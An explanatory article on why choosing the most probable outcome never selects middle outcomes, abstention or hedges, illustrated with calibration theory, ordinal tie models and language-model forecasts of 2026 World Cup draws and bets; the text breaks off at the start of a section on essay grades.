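# How choosing the most probable option removes middle outcomes, abstention and compromise

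## Why an accurate forecast can lead to a choice that never varies

A probabilistic model uses what is known about a case to assign a probability to each possible outcome. Weather services, bookmakers and hospitals use such models, and a language model is one too, since it works by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. People usually want a single answer, and the most common way to get one is to choose the option with the highest probability. Statisticians call that option the *mode* of the distribution, and choosing it is an *argmax decision*, after "argmax", the mathematical shorthand for finding it. The rule is simple and often sensible, but it ignores everything in the forecast except which option is most probable. As a result, someone who follows it over many cases may never choose an outcome that happens often.

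Suppose a process has three possible outcomes, low, middle and high, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29 in each of 100 cases. Suppose also that these probabilities are accurate, so that low occurs about 45 times, middle 26 times and high 29 times. Choosing the most probable outcome gives "low" all 100 times, even though about 55 of the cases turn out to be middle or high. Checking the model's probabilities wouldn't uncover an error.

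Always naming "low" is the best choice if the aim is to be right as often as possible. It is right 45 times in 100, and no other way of naming outcomes from this forecast does better. Drawing names at random in the forecast's own proportions produces all three outcomes at realistic rates, but is right only about 35 times in 100 (0.45² + 0.26² + 0.29² ≈ 0.354). Always naming "low" becomes a problem when people want something else from the 100 answers, such as a picture of what the 100 cases will look like, or when some mistakes do more harm than others.

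### What calibration guarantees

The sense in which the model's numbers are "right" has a name. A model is *calibrated* if, of all the cases to which it gives probability *p*, a share *p* turn out to happen. For several outcomes at once, Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, writes the condition as

$$P(Y = i \mid f(X) = p) = p_i \quad \text{for every outcome } i,$$

where $X$ is what the model sees, $f(X)$ is its forecast (a list of probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$) and $Y$ is what happens. In words: collect all the cases in which the model gave exactly this list, and check that outcome $i$ occurs in a share $p_i$ of them. (Stronger versions also require this within subgroups of the cases.)

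A model can be calibrated without having learned much. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that a predictor that always returns the overall average is perfectly calibrated, as is the best possible predictor. The model in the example may have learned only the *base rates* (how often each outcome occurs across all cases) and nothing about individual cases. A better-informed model would give different forecasts for different cases, and its most probable outcome might then vary too, but often it would still never be the middle one.

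Many published tests of calibration check only part of the full condition. Wang describes "argmax calibration", which checks only the top probability, such as whether outcomes given a highest probability of 0.45 happen 45% of the time. The most common measure, the expected calibration error, has the same restriction, as Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, explains. In the example, a model that gave probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 would pass this test perfectly while badly underestimating the middle outcome. A good score on the usual measure is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities are accurate for outcomes that never rank first.

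### From probabilities to a choice

Choosing well requires some account of what each choice is worth. Let $s$ be the state of the world, $a$ an action, and $u(s,a)$ the value, or utility, of taking action $a$ when the state is $s$. The *expected utility* of an action is its value averaged over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\, u(s,a).$$

*Expected-utility selection* means taking the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats this rule as the basic slogan of the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. Statisticians often work with losses instead of utilities, which only reverses the sign, so the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss.

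Gopalan and Hu give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and leaving it at home on a wet day incurs a loss of 0.9. If the probability of rain is 0.3, carrying it has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 and leaving it has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The sensible policy is to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. A person who prepares only for the most probable weather will leave it at home whenever the chance of rain is below 50%, and will get wet on many of those days.

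Calibration makes these calculations trustworthy. Simeone gives a proof that if a model is calibrated, expected-utility selection using its forecasts is at least as good, on average, as any other policy that uses only those forecasts. Among all the cases that share a forecast, calibration means that states occur at the rates forecast, so the average utility of any action equals the expected utility calculated from the forecast. The action with the highest expected utility is therefore the best single action for that group, and the same holds for every other group. The guarantee covers only averages. If an uninformative model gives very different cases the same forecast, the decision-maker has to treat them all alike.

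The guarantee doesn't hold without calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of heart disease risk on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, but one was well calibrated and the other overestimated risk. With the traditional cut-off of 20% risk over ten years, the calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other would select 206. The cut-off departs from the argmax decision because doctors consider treating a man with a 20% risk even though he most probably won't develop the disease in that time.

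### The one loss function that favours the mode

The scoring rule behind the argmax decision is *zero-one loss*, under which a right answer costs nothing and every wrong answer costs the same. Write $L(i,j)$ for the loss from choosing $i$ when $j$ occurs. Zero-one loss sets $L(i,j) = 0$ if $i = j$ and 1 otherwise, so the expected loss of choosing $i$ is

$$\sum_j L(i,j)\, p_j = 1 - p_i,$$

which is smallest for the outcome with the largest $p_i$. That is the whole case for the mode, and it is a sound one wherever the scoring rule fits.

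It doesn't extend any further. Gneiting (2018), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, proved that the mode is the optimal choice under zero-one loss only. He assumes that no choice costs less when it is wrong than when it is right, and that at least one costs more. He then simplifies the costs in two ways that leave the best choice unchanged: he subtracts any cost that depends on the outcome alone, and he rescales the rest so that the wrong answers cost 1 on average. With two classes this leaves a single free number. Choosing class 1 when class 2 occurs costs $c$, and choosing class 2 when class 1 occurs costs $2 - c$. If class 1 has probability $p$, the expected losses are

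$$c(1 - p) \ \text{ for choosing class 1,} \qquad (2 - c)\,p \ \text{ for choosing class 2,}$$

and class 1 is the better choice when $p$ is greater than $c/2$. The mode switches at $p = 1/2$. The two rules coincide for every $p$ only if $c = 1$, which is zero-one loss. If $c$ is smaller, then for any $p$ between $c/2$ and $1/2$ the best choice is class 1 although class 2 is more probable. The umbrella fits this pattern: after rescaling, its costs are 0.2 and 1.8, so $c = 0.2$ and the switch comes at 0.1.

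With three or more classes, the two-class argument applies to any pair in which mistaking the first class for the second carries a different penalty from mistaking the second for the first. Gneiting then shows that even when the two penalties within each pair are equal, the mode is optimal only if the penalty is also the same for every pair.

The theorem concerns the rule as a whole and doesn't imply that every argmax decision under unequal losses is a mistake. At $p = 0.9$ the mode is still the best choice for any $c$ below 1.8. Argmax chooses badly when the probabilities are close or the losses are very unequal, and ordered outcomes often involve both. For the earlier forecast of 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29, if a near miss has a loss of 1 and a miss by two steps has a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.84 for "low", 0.74 for "middle" and 1.16 for "high". The best choice is therefore "middle", even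 though it is the least probable outcome.

### When the middle can never come first

In the example, the choice never varied because the model's forecast never varied. But a model's forecast can vary between cases, sometimes strongly favouring low and sometimes high, and still never give the middle outcome the highest probability. A standard model of ordered outcomes shows when this happens.

The model supposes a hidden quantity behind the visible outcome. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) uses it for contests in which a judge compares answers from two chatbots: if the difference between them is below a threshold, the judge can't tell them apart and the result is a tie. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (2026) divides a scale of relative team strength at two thresholds in the same way. In the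 simplest version the middle band runs from $-c$ to $c$. The hidden quantity has mean $m$, which is the model's best guess for the case, and spread $s$, which covers everything the model can't foresee. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the noise, which is symmetric with a single peak at zero, the middle outcome has probability

$$P(\text{middle}) = F\!\left(\frac{c - m}{s}\right) - F\!\left(\frac{-c - m}{s}\right).$$

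The middle option's probability is largest when $m = 0$, with the best guess at the centre of the band. The middle then has probability $2F(c/s) - 1$ and each extreme has $1 - F(c/s)$. The middle is the most probable option only if $F(c/s)$ is greater than 2/3, which means its own probability is greater than 1/3. For normal noise, this requires $c/s$ to exceed about 0.43. For standard logistic noise (a bell-shaped distribution with slightly heavier tails), it requires $c/s$ to exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The logistic threshold is higher only because the logistic scale unit is smaller than a standard deviation, and it equals 0.38 when measured in standard deviations.

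If the band is narrower than that, the middle is never the most probable outcome. Its probability is highest at $m = 0$ and is below 1/3 even there, so one of the other two outcomes always has a probability above 1/3. The calculations below use logistic noise with $s = 1$ and compare a band that is too narrow with one that is easily wide enough. Negative values of $m$ give the same numbers with low and high exchanged.

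| Best guess $m$ | Narrow band ($c = 0.5$): low / middle / high | Wide band ($c = 2$): low / middle / high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 / 0.24 / 0.38 | 0.12 / 0.76 / 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 / 0.23 / 0.50 | 0.08 / 0.74 / 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.18 / 0.20 / 0.62 | 0.05 / 0.68 / 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.12 / 0.15 / 0.73 | 0.03 / 0.59 / 0.38 |

With the narrow band, the model's forecasts vary a good deal from case to case. The middle outcome occurs in 15% to 24% of cases, but the argmax decision never selects it.

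The threshold of 1/3 is an instance of a general rule. The probabilities of $K$ outcomes add up to 1, so the largest is at least $1/K$, and an outcome whose probability never exceeds $1/K$ is never the sole top choice. Exceeding $1/K$ does not guarantee being the top choice, however. With three outcomes, one at 0.35 is above 1/3 but still loses to one at 0.40. In the threshold model, exceeding 1/3 at $m = 0$ is enough for the middle outcome to be the top choice only because the two extremes are equally probable there.

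Models that rank players or programs from head-to-head contests have the same threshold. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives Rao and Kupper's formula, which adapts the logistic model to allow ties. When two competitors are equally strong, each wins with probability $1/(1 + \kappa)$ and they tie with probability $(\kappa - 1)/(\kappa + 1)$, where $\kappa$ controls how common ties are. A tie is the likeliest result only if $\kappa$ is greater than 2, which is the same as the $\ln 2$ condition because $\kappa = e^{c/s}$. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) gives a rival formula by Davidson, in which equal competitors tie with probability $\delta/(2 + \delta)$. Under that formula, a tie is the likeliest result only if $\delta$ is greater than 1.

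*Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019), on a rating system best known from chess, considers a forecast that gives the slightly stronger home player a 0.42 probability of winning, 0.38 of losing and 0.20 of drawing. The paper calls it counterintuitive that the stronger player should be more likely to lose than to draw, and proposes requiring that a draw be the most probable result between equals. The resulting model predicts draws in at least a third of games. The intuition seems mistaken. A draw is more likely when opponents are evenly matched than when they aren't, but it can still be less likely than a win for either side. The paper's own tests, on ten seasons of English football in which about a quarter of matches were draws, weakly support this. The requirement barely changed the accuracy of the probabilities in most seasons and made it somewhat worse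 in the two with the fewest draws.

Whether the middle outcome can ever be the most probable depends on the model's assumptions. The width of the band may vary. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) allows the chance of a tie to depend on the two players' average strength, so a tie could be the most likely result in some pairings and never in others. Some information may also be relevant only to the middle outcome, and a model that only shifts $m$ up and down can't make full use of it. *Ordinal versus nominal regression models and the problem of correctly predicting draws* demonstrates this limitation but found that it had little effect on predictive accuracy in practice.

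The spread $s$ isn't fixed either. It measures the variation the model can't predict, so a model with better information has a smaller $s$. In the narrow-band example, cutting $s$ from 1 to below about 0.72 would raise $c/s$ above the threshold, and some of the choices would then be the middle option. If the noise is pure chance, no model can reduce $s$ that far.

Even when the band is wide enough for the middle to be the mode at some values of $m$, it may not be the mode across the whole band. With logistic noise, $s = 1$ and $c = 1$, the middle is the mode only while $m$ lies within 0.68 of the centre, although the band extends to 1. *Prédiction optimale pour un modèle ordinal à covariables fonctionnelles* (Weinberger, Cugliari and Le Cain, 2025) compares two ways of getting a prediction from a threshold model, in this case a prediction of which of four tints a wearer of electronic glasses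 would choose. One takes the most probable class and is optimal under zero-one loss. The other takes whichever band contains $m$ and is optimal when the loss is the number of steps by which the prediction misses. The second rule returns the middle whenever $m$ falls inside the middle band, however narrow the band is, so it also covers the strip between 0.68 and 1 in the example above.

### When the extremes vanish instead

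The wide-band column of the table shows the opposite failure. If all of a model's best guesses lie between −1.5 and 1.5, its argmax decision is "middle" every time. At the upper edge of that range, the high outcome still happens in 38% of cases but is never chosen. This happens because the band is wide relative to the spread and the forecasts cluster near the band's centre. If the forecasts ranged further out, the argmax decision would sometimes be an extreme (at $m = 2$, high has a probability of 0.50 against 0.48 for the middle).

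The usual Elo update rule makes no explicit provision for draws, but *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* shows that, for equal players, the rule implies probabilities of 0.25 for a win, 0.50 for a draw and 0.25 for a loss. An argmax decision on those probabilities would predict a draw in every even contest. Argmax selects the most common outcome among cases the model does not distinguish, so whether it favours the middle or an extreme depends on the problem.

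### Counting choices and adding up probabilities

One way to estimate how many of the 100 cases will turn out middle is to pick the most probable outcome for each case and count the results. Researchers who study how to estimate class shares call this "classify and count", and in the example it gives 100, 0 and 0. The other way, called "probabilistic classify and count", is to add up each outcome's probabilities across the cases, which gives 45, 26 and 29.

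Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that the second method recovers the true share exactly if the model is perfectly calibrated on the cases in question. The proof groups the cases by the probability that the model gave them. With perfect calibration, that probability times the number of cases in a group equals the number in which the event happened, so adding up the groups gives the total number of events. Moreo works with two classes, but the argument extends to any number by treating each outcome in turn as "this one or not". Collecting more cases does not correct the count of argmax decisions, since a hundred thousand forecasts of 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29 will still never select the middle outcome.

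Studies of football have found both draw probabilities that are accurate on average and models that miss every draw. In *Stochastic modelling of football matches* (2023), the draw probabilities averaged 27.48% over 2,611 matches, and 27.42% of those matches ended in a draw. In *Combining Machine Learning and Human Experts to Predict Match Outcomes in Football* (2020), three of the four models correctly predicted none of the 75 draws in a test set.

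Adding up probabilities doesn't require full calibration, only that the average probability match the overall rate, since errors in individual forecasts can cancel out. Van Calster and colleagues call this weaker condition "mean calibration". It can still fail when a model is used on a new population. They describe a model for coronary artery disease that researchers developed on patients from 18 centres in Europe and America and then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. It overestimated risk there, so its probabilities would have added up to too many cases. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) regards both ways of counting as inadequate for populations whose class shares may have changed, and says that practitioners often use them without knowing of better ones.

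An ordinary accuracy check won't reveal the missing outcomes. For a calibrated model, the average of the top probabilities equals the share of argmax decisions that turn out right. In the example both are 45%, so expected and actual accuracy match exactly. You can detect the problem only by comparing how often each outcome is chosen with how often it occurs.

### Missing outcomes and missing actions

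So far, each choice has been the name of an outcome. The decision-maker says "low", "middle" or "high", and one of the three is right. In this setting, the argmax decision removes any *missing outcome*, one that is possible, and perhaps common, but never the most probable. The model's probabilities still include that outcome, so adding them up across cases gives the right totals. *Sampling*, which means drawing an answer at random according to those probabilities, returns the outcome to the list of answers but makes the answers somewhat less accurate.

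Often, however, the available actions don't correspond one to one with the states of the world. Simeone notes that they can include *abstention*, in which the system declines to act and perhaps passes the case to a person or a larger model, and "safe" actions, whose results are predictable in every state. These are *hedging actions*, which do acceptably in every state but are the best action in none. A decision-maker who first settles on the most probable state and then takes the best action for that state will never choose a hedging action, which makes it a *missing action*.

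Suppose there are two states, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Action A is worth 10 in the first state and nothing in the second, action B is worth 10 in the second and nothing in the first, and a hedge is worth 7 in either. The expected utilities are 6 for A, 4 for B and 7 for the hedge. Planning for the most probable state leads to A. Sampling a state and then taking the best action for it leads to A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, with an average value of 5.2. Neither method ever chooses the hedge. Even perfect probabilities don't identify it by themselves, because the hedge isn't a state and has no probability. Finding it requires calculating the expected value of each action across both states. The hedge is the best choice as long as neither state has a probability above 0.7, and beyond that the best choice is the action suited to the more probable state.

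## Football draws at the 2026 World Cup

Football results are ordered in the way described earlier, with a draw between a win for one side and a win for the other. At the 2026 World Cup, 29 of the 104 matches were level after 90 minutes, which is when bookmakers settle bets on the result, even if a knockout match goes to extra time or penalties. Three research groups had language models forecast every match before it kicked off, so the results could not have been in the models' training data. One group collected probabilities and bets, another asked for a single answer to each question, and the third varied the order of the questions.

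### How often a draw came first

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT (with GPT-5.5), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok. About 24 hours before each match, each model searched the web, gave probabilities for the three results and decided whether to bet up to $100 of imaginary money. Each model's average probability of a draw was between 0.227 and 0.238, which implies 24 or 25 draws over the tournament. The betting market's average, calculated from bookmakers' odds, was 0.229.

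The models' top picks contained almost no draws. The following counts come from Claude's forecasts in the data that Ding and colleagues released, for matches 1 to 94 (the group stage, the round of 32 and the first six matches of the round of 16). Claude's draw probabilities add up to 21.6, and 25 matches ended in draws. Claude rated a draw the most probable result in one match. Its top pick was right in 61 matches and wrong in 33, and 24 of those 33 matches were draws.

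The other models can't have differed much, since all four had the same top pick in 92% of matches. ChatGPT and Grok never disagreed, and the reported pattern of disagreements implies that each differed from Claude in only two of the 104 matches, so neither can have put a draw first more than three times in the 94.

Claude picked a draw only once, for Algeria against Austria, the last group match for both teams. They were level on three points, and a draw would send Austria through and very probably Algeria too. Claude gave the draw a probability of 0.45, and the match finished 3–3. In three other matches, Claude gave the draw a probability above one third, the minimum for the most probable of three outcomes, but gave a win a higher one: Egypt–Iran (0.37 against 0.39 for Egypt), Paraguay–Australia (0.35 against 0.40 for Paraguay) and Australia–Egypt (0.35 against 0.36 for Egypt). All three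 ended in draws. The draw was the betting favourite in two of the 94 matches, Algeria–Austria and Paraguay–Australia.

### Côte d'Ivoire against Ecuador

A more typical close match was Côte d'Ivoire against Ecuador in the group stage. Claude gave Côte d'Ivoire a 0.32 probability of winning, Ecuador 0.38 and the draw 0.30.

The bookmaker's odds were 3.50, 2.75 and 2.40. Odds in this decimal form are the total paid back for each dollar staked on a winning bet, so the reciprocal of each price is roughly a probability. The three reciprocals are 0.286, 0.364 and 0.417, which add up to 1.066. The excess over 1 is the bookmaker's margin, and dividing by 1.066 removes it:

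| | Côte d'Ivoire win | Draw | Ecuador win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Betting market | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The market's probability of a draw was slightly above one third, higher than Claude's, but Ecuador was still the market favourite. Choosing the most probable result from either forecast means predicting an Ecuador win, although both forecasts put the chance of that at only about 39%. Côte d'Ivoire won 1–0.

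If predictions were scored by how many steps they were from the result, with a draw one step from either win, the draw would be the best choice on Claude's numbers, even though it is the least probable of the three results. Its expected miss is 0.70 steps, compared with 0.94 for an Ecuador win and 1.06 for a Côte d'Ivoire win.

### How accurate the draw probabilities were

Grouping Claude's 94 forecasts by the probability they gave to a draw shows no clear fault:

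| Probability of a draw | Matches | Draws expected | Draws that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 25 | 3.4 | 6 |
| 0.20 to 0.29 | 60 | 15.2 | 13 |
| 0.30 or more | 9 | 3.1 | 6 |
| All | 94 | 21.6 | 25 |

Even if every probability were correct, the total would typically vary by about four draws from chance alone, so a shortfall of 3.4 is unremarkable. The top and bottom groups had more draws than expected, but they contain too few matches to conclude much.

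*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger set of 8,736 forecasts by seven models. The researchers asked about each match at three times, with and without web search, and with two forms of question. Forecasts made a day ahead gave draws an average probability of 24.7%, while 27.9% of matches were draws. That average was 3.2 percentage points too low, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.5 points too low to 4.9 points too high. The models may have underrated draws a little, but a single tournament can't settle that, however many forecasts researchers collect.

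An error of that size would explain very few of the missing draws anyway. If Claude had raised the probability of every draw by 3.2 percentage points and lowered each team's chance of winning by half that amount, a draw would have been its top pick in three of the 94 matches instead of one.

Ding and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which uses only the top pick and so reveals little about draws. They report errors from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude, and found that all four models were underconfident, meaning that their top picks won more often than their probabilities implied. They conclude that the models differ in calibration, which seems too strong a claim for 104 matches. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with Claude's spread of probabilities would have an expected error of about 0.09 on a sample this size, because the share of correct picks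 in a small group of matches rarely equals the forecast rate exactly. Claude's top probabilities imply 56 correct picks in the 94 matches, and it had 61, about one standard deviation more.

### Whether better draw models would help

Hvattum's (2017) comparison of ordinal and nominal regression models, mentioned earlier, comes close to testing whether a model built to recognise draws would predict more of them. A nominal model gives each result its own weights, so unlike an ordinal model it can make full use of a fact that favours a draw over both wins. This made little difference to accuracy.

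The last group matches suggest why. An ordinal model doesn't account well for facts like both teams being content with a draw, and this fact helped Claude with Algeria–Austria and Egypt–Iran. But few matches have such a feature, and it doesn't reliably lead to a draw when they do. Claude also gave the draw a higher probability than the market did for Switzerland–Canada, where both teams were almost through already, and for Norway–France, where both had qualified and a draw would leave France top of the group. Switzerland won 2–1 and France won 4–1.

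A better model would predict draws at close to their true rate only if a draw were the most likely result in 25 or 30 of the tournament's matches. Nothing in these studies suggests that so many such matches exist. If most draws come from matches in which a draw had a probability of 0.2 to 0.3, most draws will still not be the top pick even if the forecasts improve.

### When a model has to name one result

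In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six models for seven answers about each match, including the result, the exact score and whether there would be more than two goals. They didn't ask for probabilities. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and Seed 2.0 Pro, all with web search and their highest reasoning setting.

Each model predicted between 8 and 14 draws, and the tournament had 29. Wang and colleagues count 27 because they record three draws in the round of 32, when there were five. On either count, even the model that predicted the most draws predicted only about half as many as occurred.

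Eight to 14 draws is still far more than an argmax decision on the three results would probably give, judging by Claude's single draw pick in the other study. A likely reason is that all seven answers on the card had to agree with the exact score. A model that settled on 1–1 therefore had to name a draw as the result, whatever it thought of the two teams' chances of winning. The published results don't show how often this happened.

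### How the grouping of options changes the answer

Suppose that the home side scores 1.4 goals on average and the away side 1.1, and that each side's goals follow a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of occasional events) independently of the other's. Real scores aren't quite independent, but this is a common starting point for football models. The probability of a score of $h$–$a$ is then

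$$P(h, a) = \frac{e^{-1.4}\,1.4^{h}}{h!} \times \frac{e^{-1.1}\,1.1^{a}}{a!}.$$

The same distribution gives these answers to three questions:

| Question | Most probable answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| What will the score be? | 1–1 | 12.6% |
| Will it be a home win, a draw or an away win? | Home win | 43.8% |
| Will the home side win? | No | 56.2% |

The first answer implies a draw, the second a home win, and the third that the home side won't win. None of them involves a mistake. No winning score for the home side is as likely as 1–1, but there are many of them, such as 1–0 (11.5%), 2–1 (8.8%) and 2–0 (8.0%), and together they total 43.8%. Draws have fewer likely scores, with 1–1 and 0–0 making up more than three quarters of their 26.6% total. Merging the draw and the away win into one option makes that option more probable than a home win, which was the most probable of the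 three results.

Which option is most probable therefore depends on how someone has divided the possibilities, and the probabilities don't determine which division to use. Choosing by expected utility avoids this problem. If a bet pays the same for 1–0 and 2–1, its expected value is the same whether the calculation treats them as two outcomes or one.

Schröder and colleagues tested the effect of question order. Half of their prompts asked for the most likely score before the probabilities, and the other half asked for the probabilities and average goals before the most likely score. Asking for probabilities first raised the share of predicted scores that were draws by 3.98 percentage points. Predictions of 1–1 rose by 4.05 points, which accounts for the whole increase. The average stated probability of a draw fell by 0.21 points. Forecast accuracy didn't measurably change.

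The second prompt hardly changed the models' stated probabilities, but it made them predict more drawn scores, so counting only the scores would wrongly suggest that they expected more draws. Cases where a model predicted a drawn score but gave a win the highest probability became 5.36 points more common. Schröder and colleagues point out that these two answers can be consistent, as the Poisson example shows. A plausible explanation for the change is that a model that starts with the score picks a result and then a score to fit it, whereas one that starts with probabilities and average goals comes closer to working out the likeliest score. The experiment measured only the outputs, so it can't confirm this.

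The predicted scores in Wang and colleagues' study also don't seem to come from calculating the most likely score. The models picked 2–1 28.0% of the time, although no score occurred in more than 13.5% of matches. In the Poisson model, a side's most likely number of goals is its average rounded down (when the average isn't a whole number). So 2–1 is the most likely score only if the first side averages between two and three goals and the second between one and two, for a total above three. The tournament averaged 2.9 goals per match, so this should have been true of a minority of matches, and many of the high-scoring matches were mismatches in which the weaker side would average less than one goal. The models probably picked 2–1 because it looks like a typical football win.

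Because of rounding down, a forecaster who names the most likely score for every match will usually predict fewer goals in total than are scored, even if the forecaster's probabilities are correct. The models predicted fewer goals than the 303 scored in the tournament, but they predicted 2–1 so often that rounding down can't be the whole explanation.

### The case for naming the favourite

The World Cup evidence favours the argmax decision if the aim is to name as many correct results as possible. In Ding and colleagues' results, the market's favourite was right in 68.3% of matches. ChatGPT and Grok equalled that, while Claude was right in 66.4% and Gemini in 65.4%. In Wang and colleagues' study, backing the bookmaker's favourite every time was right in 64.4% of matches, and the six models averaged 63.9%. Of the six, only Claude did better than the favourite, by two matches. A majority vote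 of the six models was right in 65.4%, one match more than the favourite.

The models' probabilities were hardly better than the market's either. On the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the three probabilities (lower is better), the market scored 0.469 in Ding and colleagues' comparison and the best model 0.471. Schröder and colleagues found one model, Gemini, very slightly ahead two hours before kick-off, with 0.497 to the bookmakers' 0.498. This isn't surprising, since the models could look up the odds. In Ding and colleagues' study, each model's probabilities for a win by the first-named team correlated at 0.97 or higher with the market's.

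Claude expected 21.6 draws in the 94 matches, and could have named a realistic number by picking a draw in the 21 matches where it gave one a probability of at least 0.28. Those picks would have been right seven times. Claude's actual top picks for the same matches were right 12 times, so its total correct picks would have fallen from 61 to 56. Based on Claude's own probabilities, the expected loss was about three correct picks. Sampling every result at random from the forecast would have been expected to lose more, because it would also have replaced picks in matches with a strong favourite.

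A loss of five matches in 94 is modest if the purpose is to produce a realistic-looking set of results, such as a simulated tournament table. It is unnecessary for estimating the number of draws, because adding up the draw probabilities does that without changing any picks.

### Betting on favourites and betting for value

Betting separates the most probable result from the best action, because different results pay different amounts. If a result has probability $p$ and decimal odds $o$, a one-dollar bet on it has an expected profit of

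$$p \times o - 1,$$

and the bet is worth making only if $p$ is greater than $1/o$. Gamblers call this value betting.

For Côte d'Ivoire–Ecuador, Claude's probabilities and the listed odds imply an expected loss of 9 cents per dollar bet on Ecuador, an expected loss of about 18 cents on the draw and an expected profit of 12 cents on Côte d'Ivoire. Maximizing expected utility would have meant betting on Côte d'Ivoire, although Claude thought Ecuador was more likely to win. Claude bet $25 on Ecuador and lost. The same bet on Côte d'Ivoire would have made a profit of $62.50, but one result is no evidence that it was a good bet. It was good only if Côte d'Ivoire's true chance of winning was above 1/3.50, or about 0.286, which is between the market's estimate of 0.27 and Claude's of 0.32.

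In many other matches, Claude bet on something other than its top pick. It bet on the draw in 25 of the 94 matches, although it thought a draw the most likely result in only one. Choosing by expected value can therefore select the middle outcome even when that outcome is never the most probable. Eight of the 25 bets won, for a profit of $25 on stakes of $467, which is about what one would expect from bets with no edge.

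Over the whole tournament, Ding and colleagues report the following results, with a simple rule for comparison:

| | Bets | Staked | Profit or loss | Return | Share of bets against the market favourite | Return on those bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | 58% | −24% |
| ChatGPT | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% | 36% | −14% |
| Gemini | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% | 14% | −12% |
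| Grok | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% | 5% | +33% |
| $100 on every favourite | 104 | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% | none | none |

Staking $100 on the market's favourite in every match made more money than any of the models did, with about the same return per dollar as the best of them. The models' success rates when betting against the favourite were between 21% and 40%. Ding and colleagues say that betting against the market was unprofitable for all four models, but their own figures show that Grok made a profit on its five such bets. Betting against the market more often did not always lead to a worse overall result, since ChatGPT did it more than Gemini and had a better return.

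Some of the bets also seem to have been settled wrongly. Belgium's match with Senegal was 2–2 after 90 minutes, according to SuperSport's *Controversial penalty sees Belgium defeat Lions of Teranga* (2026), and Flashscore reports that Argentina beat Cape Verde only after extra time. Both should count as draws, but the released data list them as wins for the favourite. Correcting the two matches reduces the profit from backing favourites from $1,041 to about $711, and any similar mistakes in later rounds would reduce it further. Claude had bet $20 on a draw between Belgium and Senegal, and settling that bet correctly changes Claude's return on bets against the market from −24% to −14% over the first 94 matches.

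Neither figure is good evidence that backing favourites makes money. The bookmakers' margin averaged about 5%, so the rule had an expected loss of around $500 on stakes of $10,400, and chance could easily move the result by $800 in either direction. Favourites did unusually well at this World Cup. Those that the market gave a chance of about 48% won 62% of the time, and those at about 62% won 78%. The comparison is better evidence that the models, using the same public information as the market, didn't reliably improve on picking the favourite.

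### Why a small edge is usually an illusion

Value betting is expected-utility selection, which is the best policy if the probabilities are right. But a model's estimates will be too high for some results and too low for others, and a value bettor places money mostly on the overestimated results, because those look underpriced.

How much this matters depends on how the size of the model's errors compares with the size of the market's. Let $m$ be the market's probability for a result, $q$ the model's and $p$ the true one. Suppose that the true probability differs from the market's by a typical amount $d$ (a standard deviation), and that the model's estimate differs from the truth by a typical amount $e$. If both differences are normally distributed, average zero and are independent of each other, the true edge to expect from an apparent edge of $q - m$ is

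$$E[\,p - m \mid q - m\,] = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + e^2}\,(q - m).$$

Suppose a market is typically wrong by one percentage point and a model by three. The fraction is 1/(1 + 9), so only a tenth of any apparent edge is real. If the market puts the chance of a draw at 25% and the model puts it at 29%, the best estimate is 25.4%. With a 5% margin, the bookmaker offers odds of about 3.81. At those odds, the expected profit from betting on the draw is 10.5 cents per dollar using the model's figure, but the best estimate gives an expected loss of about 3 cents.

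The edges Claude acted on were smaller than in this example. In its 25 bets on draws, its probability was typically about two percentage points above the market's. When the researchers asked it to review several of its losing bets, Claude described the edge as within the noise of its estimates. Testing whether such an edge is real takes a lot of data. For a result that happens a quarter of the time, the standard error of the observed rate falls to one percentage point after about 1,900 matches, or 18 World Cups of this size.

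A bettor can allow for this by moving each estimate most of the way towards the market's before calculating expected values, and by not betting when the remaining edge doesn't cover the margin. The bettor would still be choosing by expected utility, but with more realistic probabilities, and in most matches would not bet.

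## Grades, scores and classification thresholds

A bettor knows from the odds how much money each mistake would cost, but mistakes in grading rarely have a set penalty. Someone who turns a forecast into a single grade, whether for an essay or for the severity of a disease, has to decide how much worse it is to miss by three grades than by one, and the best grade to report depends on that decision.

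Suppose a model predicts the grade that an examiner will give an essay, on a scale from 1 to 5:

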